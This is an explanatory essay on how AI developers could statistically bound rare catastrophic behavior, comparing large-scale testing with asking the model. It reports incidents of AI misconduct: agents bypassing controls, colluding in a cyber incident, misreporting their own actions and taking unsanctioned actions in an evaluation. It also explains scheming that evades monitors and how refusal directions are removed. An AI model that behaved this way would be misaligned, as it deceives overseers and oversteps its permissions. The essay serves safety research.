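# Bounding rare catastrophic behavior in AI models: testing compared with asking the model

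## What is being bounded, and what would count as a bound?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build large AI models, release them to huge numbers of people, and increasingly let them act on their own by running code, moving files and operating other software. Before a release, the developer wants to be able to claim that the model will almost never do something catastrophic. Broadly, it can support that claim by running the model many times and counting what goes wrong, or by trying to learn from the model itself what it would do. Very rare behavior creates a different problem for each method.

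The claim is about propensity, which is how likely a model is to behave in a given way under given circumstances, rather than capability. A model may be able to wipe a company's backups and have almost no tendency to do so. The behavior of most concern here is defection, a deliberate, seriously harmful act by a model against the intentions of those who deploy it. Many harmful acts are not defection. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that disabled security alerts because it had read a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. That was a bad mistake, but on OpenAI's account the agent was trying to follow an instruction. It would have been defection if the agent had disabled the alerts so that nobody would notice what it did next.

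The unit of counting is an episode, which is one complete run of the model, anything from a single reply to a long task with tools. The failure rate, p, is the probability that one episode, drawn from a stated distribution, contains the catastrophic behavior. Without the distribution, p means very little, because the same model may have one p when answering questions about recipes and a very different p when running as an unattended agent with administrator rights. The test distribution is the mix of inputs and circumstances from which a developer draws its tests. A clean test is a test episode in which the catastrophic behavior did not occur.

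### From a failure rate to a number of failures

Suppose a model runs for N episodes after release. If the episodes are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophic failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

and the expected number of failures is N times p. Take a p of one in a million, which sounds very safe, and 100 million episodes. The expected number of failures is 100, and the chance of getting through with none is zero for any practical purpose.

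Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with a deployed model that might process billions of queries every day. If each query counts as an episode, such a model gets through 100 million episodes in a couple of hours. To keep the chance of even one failure over 100 million episodes below 1%, p would have to be below about one in ten billion.

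Assuming that episodes are independent is convenient but sometimes wrong. Copies of a model share the same weights, and they may be able to communicate. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents bypassed internal controls during training and coordinated their actions in a cyber incident involving the software platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Failures of this kind cluster, which for a given p makes at least one failure less likely but increases the damage when failures occur. However the episodes depend on one another, the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed N times p, so a low enough limit on p is still useful.

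A record with no failures in it cannot stand in for that limit. A model with a p of one in a million will pass 10,000 tests without a single failure about 99 times out of 100. A model whose p is exactly zero will pass them too, and the two test records look identical. (The number of clean tests needed to tell such models apart turns out to be painfully large.)

A developer would use the limit in a safety case, a term from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who on this view should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. Somebody therefore has to decide how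 much risk is tolerable and then argue that the system stays below that level. For a model that will run for hundreds of millions of episodes, reporting that a search found no catastrophic behavior is not enough to make that argument.

"Iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge, is a sensible way to handle ordinary faults, but it doesn't help with an event that must not happen even once. CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI before he resigned, complained that the company relies heavily on this approach. He argued for safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

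### Three reasons why a failure can be rare

Let D(x) be the share of episodes with input x, where x is the whole situation, including the prompt, files, tools and date. Let q(x) be the probability that the model fails on x. Then p is the sum of D(x) × q(x) over all inputs. The same small p can arise because the inputs that cause failures are rare or because the model is unlikely to fail on any given input.

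One reason catastrophic behavior can be rare is that a model's output is partly random even when the input is fixed. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually draws one of them at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer 999,999 times and a disastrous one the next time. In this case q(x) is tiny, and it may be about equally tiny for every input. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreaking technique (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) that looks ineffective after thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after a million attempts in real use. If only chance prevents a failure, anyone who repeats the same prompt often enough will see it.

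Rare failures can also come from unusual inputs. The model fails often, perhaps every time, on inputs that hardly ever come up, so D(x) is tiny and q(x) is large. The agent that disabled the security alerts may be an example, because the failure required an instruction about messages to be combined with a task that involved monitoring notifications. Repeating ordinary prompts a billion times would not reveal it.

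Finally, a model may have a standing disposition to act catastrophically in a particular circumstance, and behave impeccably until that circumstance arises. In the formula this looks just like an unusual input, but tests may by their nature leave out the circumstance, such as the absence of anybody watching. Scheming is the case that people worry about most. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from those its developers intended. A scheming system may present itself as cooperative while people monitor or evaluate it, and pursue its actual goals when the risk of detection is low or the gain is worth the risk. If it judges its situation well, q(x) is close to zero on every test.

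Each of these sources could produce 100 failures over 100 million episodes. Chance in the output would probably spread them across the whole period. A standing disposition might produce none for a year and then all 100 in an afternoon, because a security hole had opened or a monitoring system had gone down.

### Testing and asking

Testing means running episodes, checking each one for the behavior, and inferring p from the count. The hard part is making the test distribution resemble real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a recent attempt called Deployment Simulation. The researchers take anonymized conversations that users had with an earlier model, keep the history, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They count misbehavior in these replies and, after release, compare the count with real traffic. They tried this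 on four models of the GPT-5 series with roughly 1.3 million conversations. When the frequency of a type of misbehavior changed significantly between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. This is a real advance for common faults, but the researchers concede that risks at the level of one in tens of millions of conversations are hard to catch. If a behavior occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of 1.3 million has only about a 12% chance of containing even one case.

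OpenAI accepts that it cannot test a model in every possible environment. It also gives AI auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for bad behavior by changing the task, watching the response and trying again. This search is well suited to unusual inputs, but it does not by itself yield a failure rate. Finding a failure shows that the model can fail. When an auditor finds nothing, it is hard to tell how much of that result reflects the model and how much reflects the auditor's skill.

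Asking means putting the question to the model directly ("is there any situation in which you would disable your monitoring?") or looking for the answer in its internal workings. A handful of questions takes very little compute compared with millions of test episodes, and a true answer could cover situations that nobody thought to test. But the model has to contain accurate information about its own dispositions, which is far from obvious, and the answer has to reflect that information. Getting a model to report such information truthfully when nobody can check the answer is an unsolved problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. A developer that wants to rest a safety case on the answer also needs a way to find out how often such answers are wrong.

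A self-report is what a model says about its own behavior when asked, and the model produces it in the same way as any other text. The Deployment Simulation researchers found that GPT-5.1 had been using its browser tool as a calculator while telling users that it had run a web search. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026, was also not always honest about which actions it had taken, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. These reports were about past actions, and a report about what the model would do in some future situation is presumably harder to get right.

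An elicited belief is what the model internally takes to be true, obtained by any method. "Belief" here means something like information in the network that affects what the model does, and doesn't imply consciousness. A self-report can differ from the belief behind it, and the belief can itself be wrong. A better method of elicitation would help if the model has an accurate belief about its own behavior but misreports it. If the belief itself is wrong, even a perfect lie detector would classify the model's false report as honest.

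Even a sincere and accurate-looking answer from the model supports a different kind of conclusion from a test count. A statistical upper bound comes from a sample. Saying that p is at most u with 95% confidence means that if p were higher than u, a test result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound does not depend on prior beliefs about the model, and it applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. A degree of belief is the probability a person assigns after weighing all the evidence, including the tests, the training history and the model's answers. A single answer from the model is not a sample of episodes, so it can change a degree of belief but cannot provide a statistical bound. How much it should change that belief depends on how often the method clears models that do have the behavior.

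Confusing the two gives badly wrong forecasts. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a standing disposition to defect in some circumstance, that the circumstance arises in one episode in 10,000, and that a model without the disposition never defects. Over 100 million episodes, the auditor therefore believes there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 10,000. Averaging over the auditor's uncertainty gives a failure probability of one in a million per episode, and using that average in the deployment formula makes a failure look certain. The p in the formula has to be the model's actual failure rate, not an average over models that might have been built.

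### Where the bound enters a safety case

Balesni and colleagues gave an early statement of how such an argument might run. They split the probability that a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome during its lifecycle into three factors, which multiply:

P(it can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it schemes)

The middle factor is a propensity that covers the model's whole life, whereas p covers one episode. The deployment formula converts one into the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is capable of scheming, so the first factor is 1. Suppose also that safeguards stop 99 of every 100 harmful attempts, and that society will tolerate a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe over 100 million episodes. Then the middle factor can be at most one in ten, and p, now counting attempts, can be at most about one in a billion. Without the safeguards, p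 could be at most about one in 100 billion. The safeguards therefore relax the limit on p by a factor of 100, but the limit is still far below anything a few thousand tests could establish.

Balesni and colleagues did not assign numbers to these factors. They thought a safety case need not end in a numerical estimate, and that current methods of producing one would very likely be miscalibrated. They also relied little on the middle factor, because they considered the science of alignment arguments too young. Their core arguments were that a model cannot scheme, that it could not do serious harm if it did, or that control measures would stop it. They used evidence that the model is unlikely to scheme only as support. They suggested that such evidence might come from looking inside a model to see whether it is trying to tell fake opportunities for misbehavior from real ones. Asking the model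 is meant to achieve something fairly similar.

Since then, safety cases have begun to enter company procedure. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each level of capability brings new complexity. Under the guidelines, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account for a Chinese financial news site, a second team member writes a dissent with an independent risk assessment, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The blogger thezvi thought the list of guidelines was good but doubted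 that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, and not deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A bound on p would matter most in deployment. During training, a developer can confine the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company relies heavily on security and sandboxing (running the model in a sealed-off environment) during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. As models gain broader access, alignment and system-level controls have to do more to prevent harm.

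Most of the evidence now available is not a rate. The Business Times notes OpenAI's warning that its published reports of misalignment describe individual instances and don't indicate frequency. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which thezvi lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not incentivize subversion, that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims about red teaming and internal use are both that nobody has seen any subversion. To derive an upper limit on p from "no attempts during internal use", Apollo would need to know how many episodes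 there were and how likely the monitors were to catch an attempt, and have grounds for thinking that internal use resembles the deployment in question.

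## How many clean tests does it take to bound a rare failure?

Ten thousand clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of one in a million. To work out how many could, assume that the tests are independent. The probability that all n of them come out clean is then

(1 − p)^n

The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, and the 95% upper bound is the p at which this probability drops to 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

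p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n the right-hand side is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The method is much older than language models. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes it as well established and typical of mechanical and electrical engineering, where engineers use it to find how many runs without a failure will certify a system to a given reliability.

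The table gives the number of clean tests needed for three limits on p. The last column uses the deployment formula to show how many episodes a model whose p equals the limit can run before the chance of at least one failure reaches 5%.

| Limit on p | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Deployment episodes before the chance of a failure reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 (about 3,000) | about 51 |
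| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 (about 30,000) | about 513 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 (about 3 million) | about 51,300 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 54% more tests, but cutting the limit on p by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. The safety case sketched earlier needed p to be at most about one in a billion even with safeguards, which would take about 3 billion clean tests at 95% confidence.

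### The test program outgrows the deployment

Nobody builds a frontier model to run it 51 times. Even 3 million clean tests, which sounds like a lot, support only about 51,000 episodes if the developer wants at most a 5% chance of any catastrophic failure. For a deployment of N episodes, that goal means

1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05

so p can be at most about 0.0513/N. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 2.996/p clean tests, which comes to

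n ≈ (2.996 / 0.0513) × N ≈ 58N

The test program therefore has to be about 58 times as large as the deployment. One of the 5% figures in this calculation is the highest chance of a failure in deployment that the developer will accept, and the other is the chance that a model just over the limit passes the tests by luck.

Even with 50% confidence, which is a very low bar for a catastrophe, a developer would need about 13.5N clean tests to limit the chance of any failure in deployment to 5%, where N is the number of deployment episodes. For 95% confidence that the chance is at most 1%, it would need about 298N. If it ran only N tests and all were clean, the result would still be compatible with a 95% chance of at least one failure in deployment, because a failure rate that gives N clean tests a 5% chance also gives N clean deployment episodes a 5% chance.

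Some of the factor of 58 comes from the choice of statistics. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them on the test record. For an observer who starts in a special kind of "complete ignorance", the probability that a program with t₀ hours of failure-free running behind it will run for another t hours without failing is

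t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. By the same reasoning, a 95% chance of no failures in a deployment of N episodes takes 19N clean tests. That is about a third of 58N, but still far more episodes than the deployment itself. The developer would need fewer tests if they had good grounds for a strong prior belief that the model is safe.

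The cost of testing depends on the length of an episode. If a short reply costs a tenth of a cent to generate, the 5.8 billion or so tests needed to clear a deployment of 100 million replies cost around $6 million, which a large developer could pay. If a long agent episode costs $5 and takes an hour, the tests for 100 million episodes cost about $29 billion, while the deployment itself costs $500 million. Even with 100,000 copies of the model working in parallel, those tests would take more than six years, and the model would be obsolete by then. These figures are assumptions for illustration, and real costs vary enormously. But as long as a test costs as much as a real episode, testing costs 58 times as much as the deployment, whatever the price per episode.

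With plain counting, developers can reduce the number of tests they need only by shrinking the deployment or accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. Estimation methods that don't require the failure to occur need fewer samples, but they rely on further assumptions.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into this limit more than 30 years ago, when computers took over the controls of aircraft. The most frequently quoted requirement for civil transport airplanes was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a critical system that fails only once per billion hours on average has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. Under their formula, an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system's reliability must see it run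 for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it will run for another billion without failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 10 billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years. They added that one failure is too few for satisfactory statistics and that the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. AI developers can run as many identical copies of a model as their chips allow, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total test hours or the cost.

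Butler and Finelli also examined shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed before the extrapolated rate reached the required level. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in failure data from a command and control system. At the 40th failure, total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. This happens because faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed early, leaving the rare ones, which take the longest to find.

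Another shortcut, running the tests faster than real time, helps only when engineers can test inputs much faster than the system receives them. A system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only about 16 days of testing. But flight control systems take ten or more inputs per second, and Butler and Finelli noted that slower systems usually spend longer on each input. Long agent episodes are similar, since a deployment may contain relatively few of them but each takes about as long to test as to run in real use.

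A developer might also point out that its earlier models, built in much the same way, all turned out fine. Littlewood and Strigini had a formula for that argument. Someone who starts with no idea of a method's success rate and then sees n successes in n attempts should put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good models in a row, the next one therefore has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini considered even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. I think most engineers would find that assumption even harder to defend for AI models, because each generation can do things that the last one couldn't.

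Self-driving cars are hard to test this way even though their target failure rate is far less demanding. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no more deadly than the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure also follows from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even then, the company would have shown only that its cars are no worse than human drivers, who kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

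### When a clean test counts for less

All these numbers are calculated on the assumption that the tests are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, but neither is true in real test programs. The judge is a person or another AI model that reads the record of each episode and decides whether the catastrophic behavior occurred.

Suppose a developer runs a model 100 times on each of 30,000 different tasks, for 3 million clean tests in all. If failures happen by chance in the model's output, with the same tiny probability on every task, all 3 million runs count as independent tests. But if the model always fails on one task in 20,000 and never on the others, there is about a 22% chance that the 30,000 tasks include none of the bad ones, however often the developer repeats them. A developer who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect can therefore claim only the bound for 30,000 tests,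 which is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million.

A developer that sees a catastrophic failure in testing will presumably retrain the model, and the count of clean tests must then restart from zero, because tests of the old version don't bound the failure rate of the new one. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. If the developer keeps retraining and retesting until some version passes, it also becomes more likely that a version passes by luck. A model whose failure rate is right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, but if a developer tries ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

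A judge that misses some failures weakens the bound in a predictable way. If the miss rate is m, failures come to light at a rate of p × (1 − m), and the number of tests becomes

n ≈ 3 / (p × (1 − m))

For a limit of one in a million, a judge that misses 20% of failures raises the number of clean tests required from 3 million to 3.75 million. A miss rate of 50% raises it to 6 million, and 90% raises it to 30 million. These increases would be tolerable if the miss rate were known, but it is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses at most 10% of failures, the developer needs 29 real failures, and the judge must catch them all. A model that almost never fails doesn't produce that many, so the developer has to stage failures or take them from a model trained to misbehave. A judge that catches staged failures may do worse on real ones, particularly if a model is trying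 to hide what it did.

Adding a second judge helps less than one might hope. Two judges that each miss 10% of failures would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent, but both of the 1993 papers rejected that assumption for software. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, a separately written program is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, a well-disguised act that fools one AI judge is more likely to fool another.

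False alarms are a separate problem because people have to review them. Even a judge that wrongly flags only one clean episode in 10,000 produces 300 cases to review over 3 million tests. If the true failure rate is one in a million, about three real failures are mixed in with them. Without the review, 300 alarms in 3 million tests support a bound of only about 1.1 in 10,000, roughly a hundred times worse than the target. Reviewing 300 cases is feasible, but 5.8 billion tests would produce about 580,000. The developer can reduce false alarms by making the judge less sensitive, but then it misses more failures and the number of tests needed goes up again.

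In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) measured how much an imperfect judge hampers the testing of real coding agents. They estimated the probability that the next session would contain a kind of failure not seen before. (When testing has found no failures at all, this probability equals p.) They identified 538 kinds of failure in about 5,000 sessions on public software projects. They drew sessions at random from this set until they could say with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. Their method lets a developer check the bound after every session and stop at any point.

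With perfect labels, this took 3,045 sessions on average. The number is large for such a modest threshold because coding agents fail in so many different ways. When an imperfect judge did part of the labeling, one method of correcting for its errors needed 6,291 sessions and another needed 8,943, about two and three times as many. The second method needed only 896 verified labels, so using a judge can save a lot of human work even though it requires more testing. The guarantee also requires that every real failure have some chance of receiving a verified label. This matters a great deal for rare catastrophes, because the judge could otherwise miss one kind of failure every time, and no number of sessions would reveal it.

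### A rate that is not rare

Counting works well when the behavior is common. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed an example in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber evaluation with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organizations.

The observed rate is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. If the true rate were 4.0%, the probability of 10 or more such runs out of 122 would be 2.5%, and if it were 14.6%, the probability of 10 or fewer would also be 2.5%. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is too high for the behavior to be called rare under these conditions. At a rate of 8%, about 35 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A handful of tests can therefore refute a claim that p is one in a million if the true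 rate is much higher, but supporting the claim when it is correct takes 3 million tests.

The pooled figure also hides large differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had nine of the 10 cases. It was run 43 times, so its rate was 21%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the other case, in 35 runs. The remaining five models had no cases in a combined 44 runs, but by the zero-failure bound, this shows only that the rate for that mix of models was below about 6.6%.

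These percentages don't estimate how often the behavior would occur in deployment. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. Some agents also used what an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent and the interval of 4.0% to 14.6% is probably too narrow. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other contexts.

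Reweighting the results would not produce a deployment rate either. Li and colleagues show how to correct for tests that come from a different distribution, but the developer has to know how much more or less often each kind of task comes up in deployment than in testing. That ratio must also have an upper limit. Nobody knows how often a deployed agent encounters a task like AISI's, and the evaluation has no runs with the filters switched on that could be reweighted to estimate a rate for deployment with filters.

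## How far can better estimation methods cut the number of tests?

Counting failures is an inefficient way to estimate how often a model fails when failures are rare. If a model fails once in a million episodes, almost every test finds no failure, and the developer learns almost nothing from it. Better methods either make failures more common during testing and correct the estimate to account for this, or use information from runs without failures.

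### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling means estimating a rare event by sampling from a model in which it is common and reweighting the results. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model, the target, gives a harmful reply to one particular prompt. The developer makes an unsafe variant of the target and draws k replies from the variant. A judge marks each reply y with h(y) = 1 if it is harmful and h(y) = 0 if it isn't. The estimated failure rate of the target on this prompt is

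(1/k) × the sum over all k replies of h(y) × P_target(y) / P_variant(y)

The fraction is the reply's weight, and it corrects for sampling from the variant instead of the target. If the variant is 1,000 times as likely as the target to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method suits language models well because they assign a probability to every word, so the developer can calculate how likely the target is to write a given reply without waiting for it to do so.

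Take a target with just two harmful replies to some prompt. It gives reply A with a probability of 8 in 10 million and reply B with a probability of 2 in 10 million, so its failure rate is one in a million. The variant gives each of them 20% of the time. The weight of A is then 4 in a million, and the weight of B is one in a million. Among 100 replies from the variant, the developer should see about 20 of each, and the estimate comes to

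(20 × 4 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 1 in a million

With 100 samples, this estimate has a standard error of about 15%. To get the same precision by counting, the developer would need about 42 million replies from the target.

Real savings are much smaller, mainly because real replies are long. The weight of a reply is a product of ratios, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). If the target and the variant differ by 5% on each of 200 tokens, all in the same direction, the product is about 17,000. A few replies with very large weights can then dominate the average, and the estimate varies widely from run to run. The variant therefore has to fail often but otherwise be as close to the target as possible.

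Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tried this on five small open models that had been through safety training. They first showed that a single reply per prompt can miss harmful behavior, by giving each model 313 harmful requests with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A model can reach these higher percentages even if it rarely misbehaves, because a request with a failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 10,000 samples.

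Angell and colleagues made the unsafe variants by steering, which changes a model's activations (the numbers its layers pass along while it runs) without retraining it. They averaged the activations separately for harmful and harmless requests, and took the difference as the direction that corresponds to refusing. Removing part of this direction makes the model refuse less. To keep the variant close to the target, they blended the two models' next-token probabilities and let the variant write only the opening of a reply before the target took over. From then on, the sampling probabilities match the target's, so the weight stops changing. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, blend and switching point that gave the steadiest estimates.

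With 1,000 samples from the variant, they mostly reproduced the rates they had found with 10,000 samples from the target. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting would have. They could estimate rates around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, while 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of containing a harmful reply. They also estimated rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). The advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

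We don't know whether the savings keep growing as failures get rarer, because 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a rate much below one in 10,000. Some of the estimates go down to 5 in a trillion, and there is no count to check them against. The experiments also used single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but the weights in it multiply across all the turns, so controlling them would be much harder in an agent episode of tens of thousands of tokens. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, which the developer has but an outside assessor may not.

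An estimate of this kind applies to one prompt, and small changes in wording can change it greatly. When another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target, some failure rates changed by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate was about one in 8 million for a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% for a request for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". Importance sampling on a fixed prompt estimates q(x) in the earlier formula for one input x, but p also depends on all the other inputs.

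### Extending a trend from the unsafe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, also starts with an unsafe variant but does without the weights. Its developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and an "abliterated" copy, which is the same model without its refusal direction. Before each token, a model computes logits, which are raw scores for all the possible next tokens, and turns them into probabilities. The method blends the logits of the two models:

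blended logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × abliterated logits

The blend is the abliterated model when α is 0 and the original model when α is 1. The software samples a token from the blend, gives it to both models, and repeats this until the reply is complete. By raising α from 0 to 1, the developer gets a series of models steadily less willing to help with harmful requests.

The developer starts at α = 0.95 and lowers it in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 replies at each step, until the blend complies with the harmful request at least half the time. The developer then works back up toward 1, drawing more replies at each step (up to 100 in the published tests) and recording how often the blend complies, until a step produces no compliance. Finally, the developer plots the logarithm of the compliance rate against α, fits a straight line, and reads off the line's value at α = 1.

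Suppose the blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold with each 0.1 increase in α, so extending the line to α = 1 gives an estimate of one in 100,000 for the original model, although nobody has seen that model comply. But with 100 replies per step, the 1% rate comes from a single reply. If two had complied by chance, the estimate would have been about one in 6,000, which is 16 times as high. Testing at more steps makes the line steadier, but a small error in the measured rates can still produce a large error in the estimate.

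The developers took prompts from a standard set of 200 harmful requests and kept those that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. They then measured how well the method separated prompts that produced at least one harmful reply in 100,000 from prompts that produced none. The method did as well as counting harmful replies while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it beat importance sampling.

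That result is weaker than it sounds. The test measures whether the method ranks prompts correctly, so estimates that were all ten times too low would score just as well. The importance sampling in the comparison also drew its samples from the abliterated model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues had found so important. The developers observed the straight line at compliance rates below 50%, and they warn that it may not hold in other settings.

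If savings of 10 to 30 times carried over to catastrophic behavior, they would cut the 3 million clean tests for a limit of one in a million to between 100,000 and 300,000. They would cut the 58N tests for a deployment of N episodes to roughly 2N to 6N, which is still more than the deployment itself. The developer would also need further samples to turn these methods' estimate of p into an upper bound.

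### Forecasting the worst prompts

Anthropic's work on rare behaviors deals with the other half of the problem, the prompts. Each prompt has its own failure rate, which the researchers call its elicitation probability, and the few prompts with the highest rates often account for much of a deployment's risk. The researchers therefore measure the rates on a small test set and use the highest ones to forecast the highest rate in a much larger set.

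The researchers convert each rate r into a score, −log(−log r), and use only the ten highest scores in the test set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, predicts that under fairly general conditions the top end of a large sample follows one of three shapes. They assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, in which the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

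Suppose the fitted line puts the worst of 100 prompts at a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on this line it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast failure rate is then about one in 500 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. So even when every prompt in a test set looks safe, the forecast can be that some prompt in deployment will fail quite often.

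Anthropic tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure rate of any prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual rate 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the 28% of forecasts that were not within a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

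A forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is. The method underestimated the highest rate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the rates instead of only the top ten. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one reply, using the deployment formula with a separate rate for each prompt. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, with test sets of 1,000 prompts and deployments of up to 500,000.

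Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which software can calculate in a single pass without generating any replies. A model can convey the same information in many other sentences, so this isn't quite the rate a developer cares about. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and checked for a key term. The forecasts were good, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but they concerned failures common enough to show up in a few hundred replies. Sampling replies also largely eliminates the savings, because 100 replies to each of 900 prompts add up to 90,000, the same number as one reply to each of 90,000 prompts.

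Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests needed. Angell and colleagues used it to estimate the failure rates of their reworded requests. They then used 30% of the requests to predict the worst rates in the other 70%. The predictions matched well, but the second set was only a little more than twice as large as the first.

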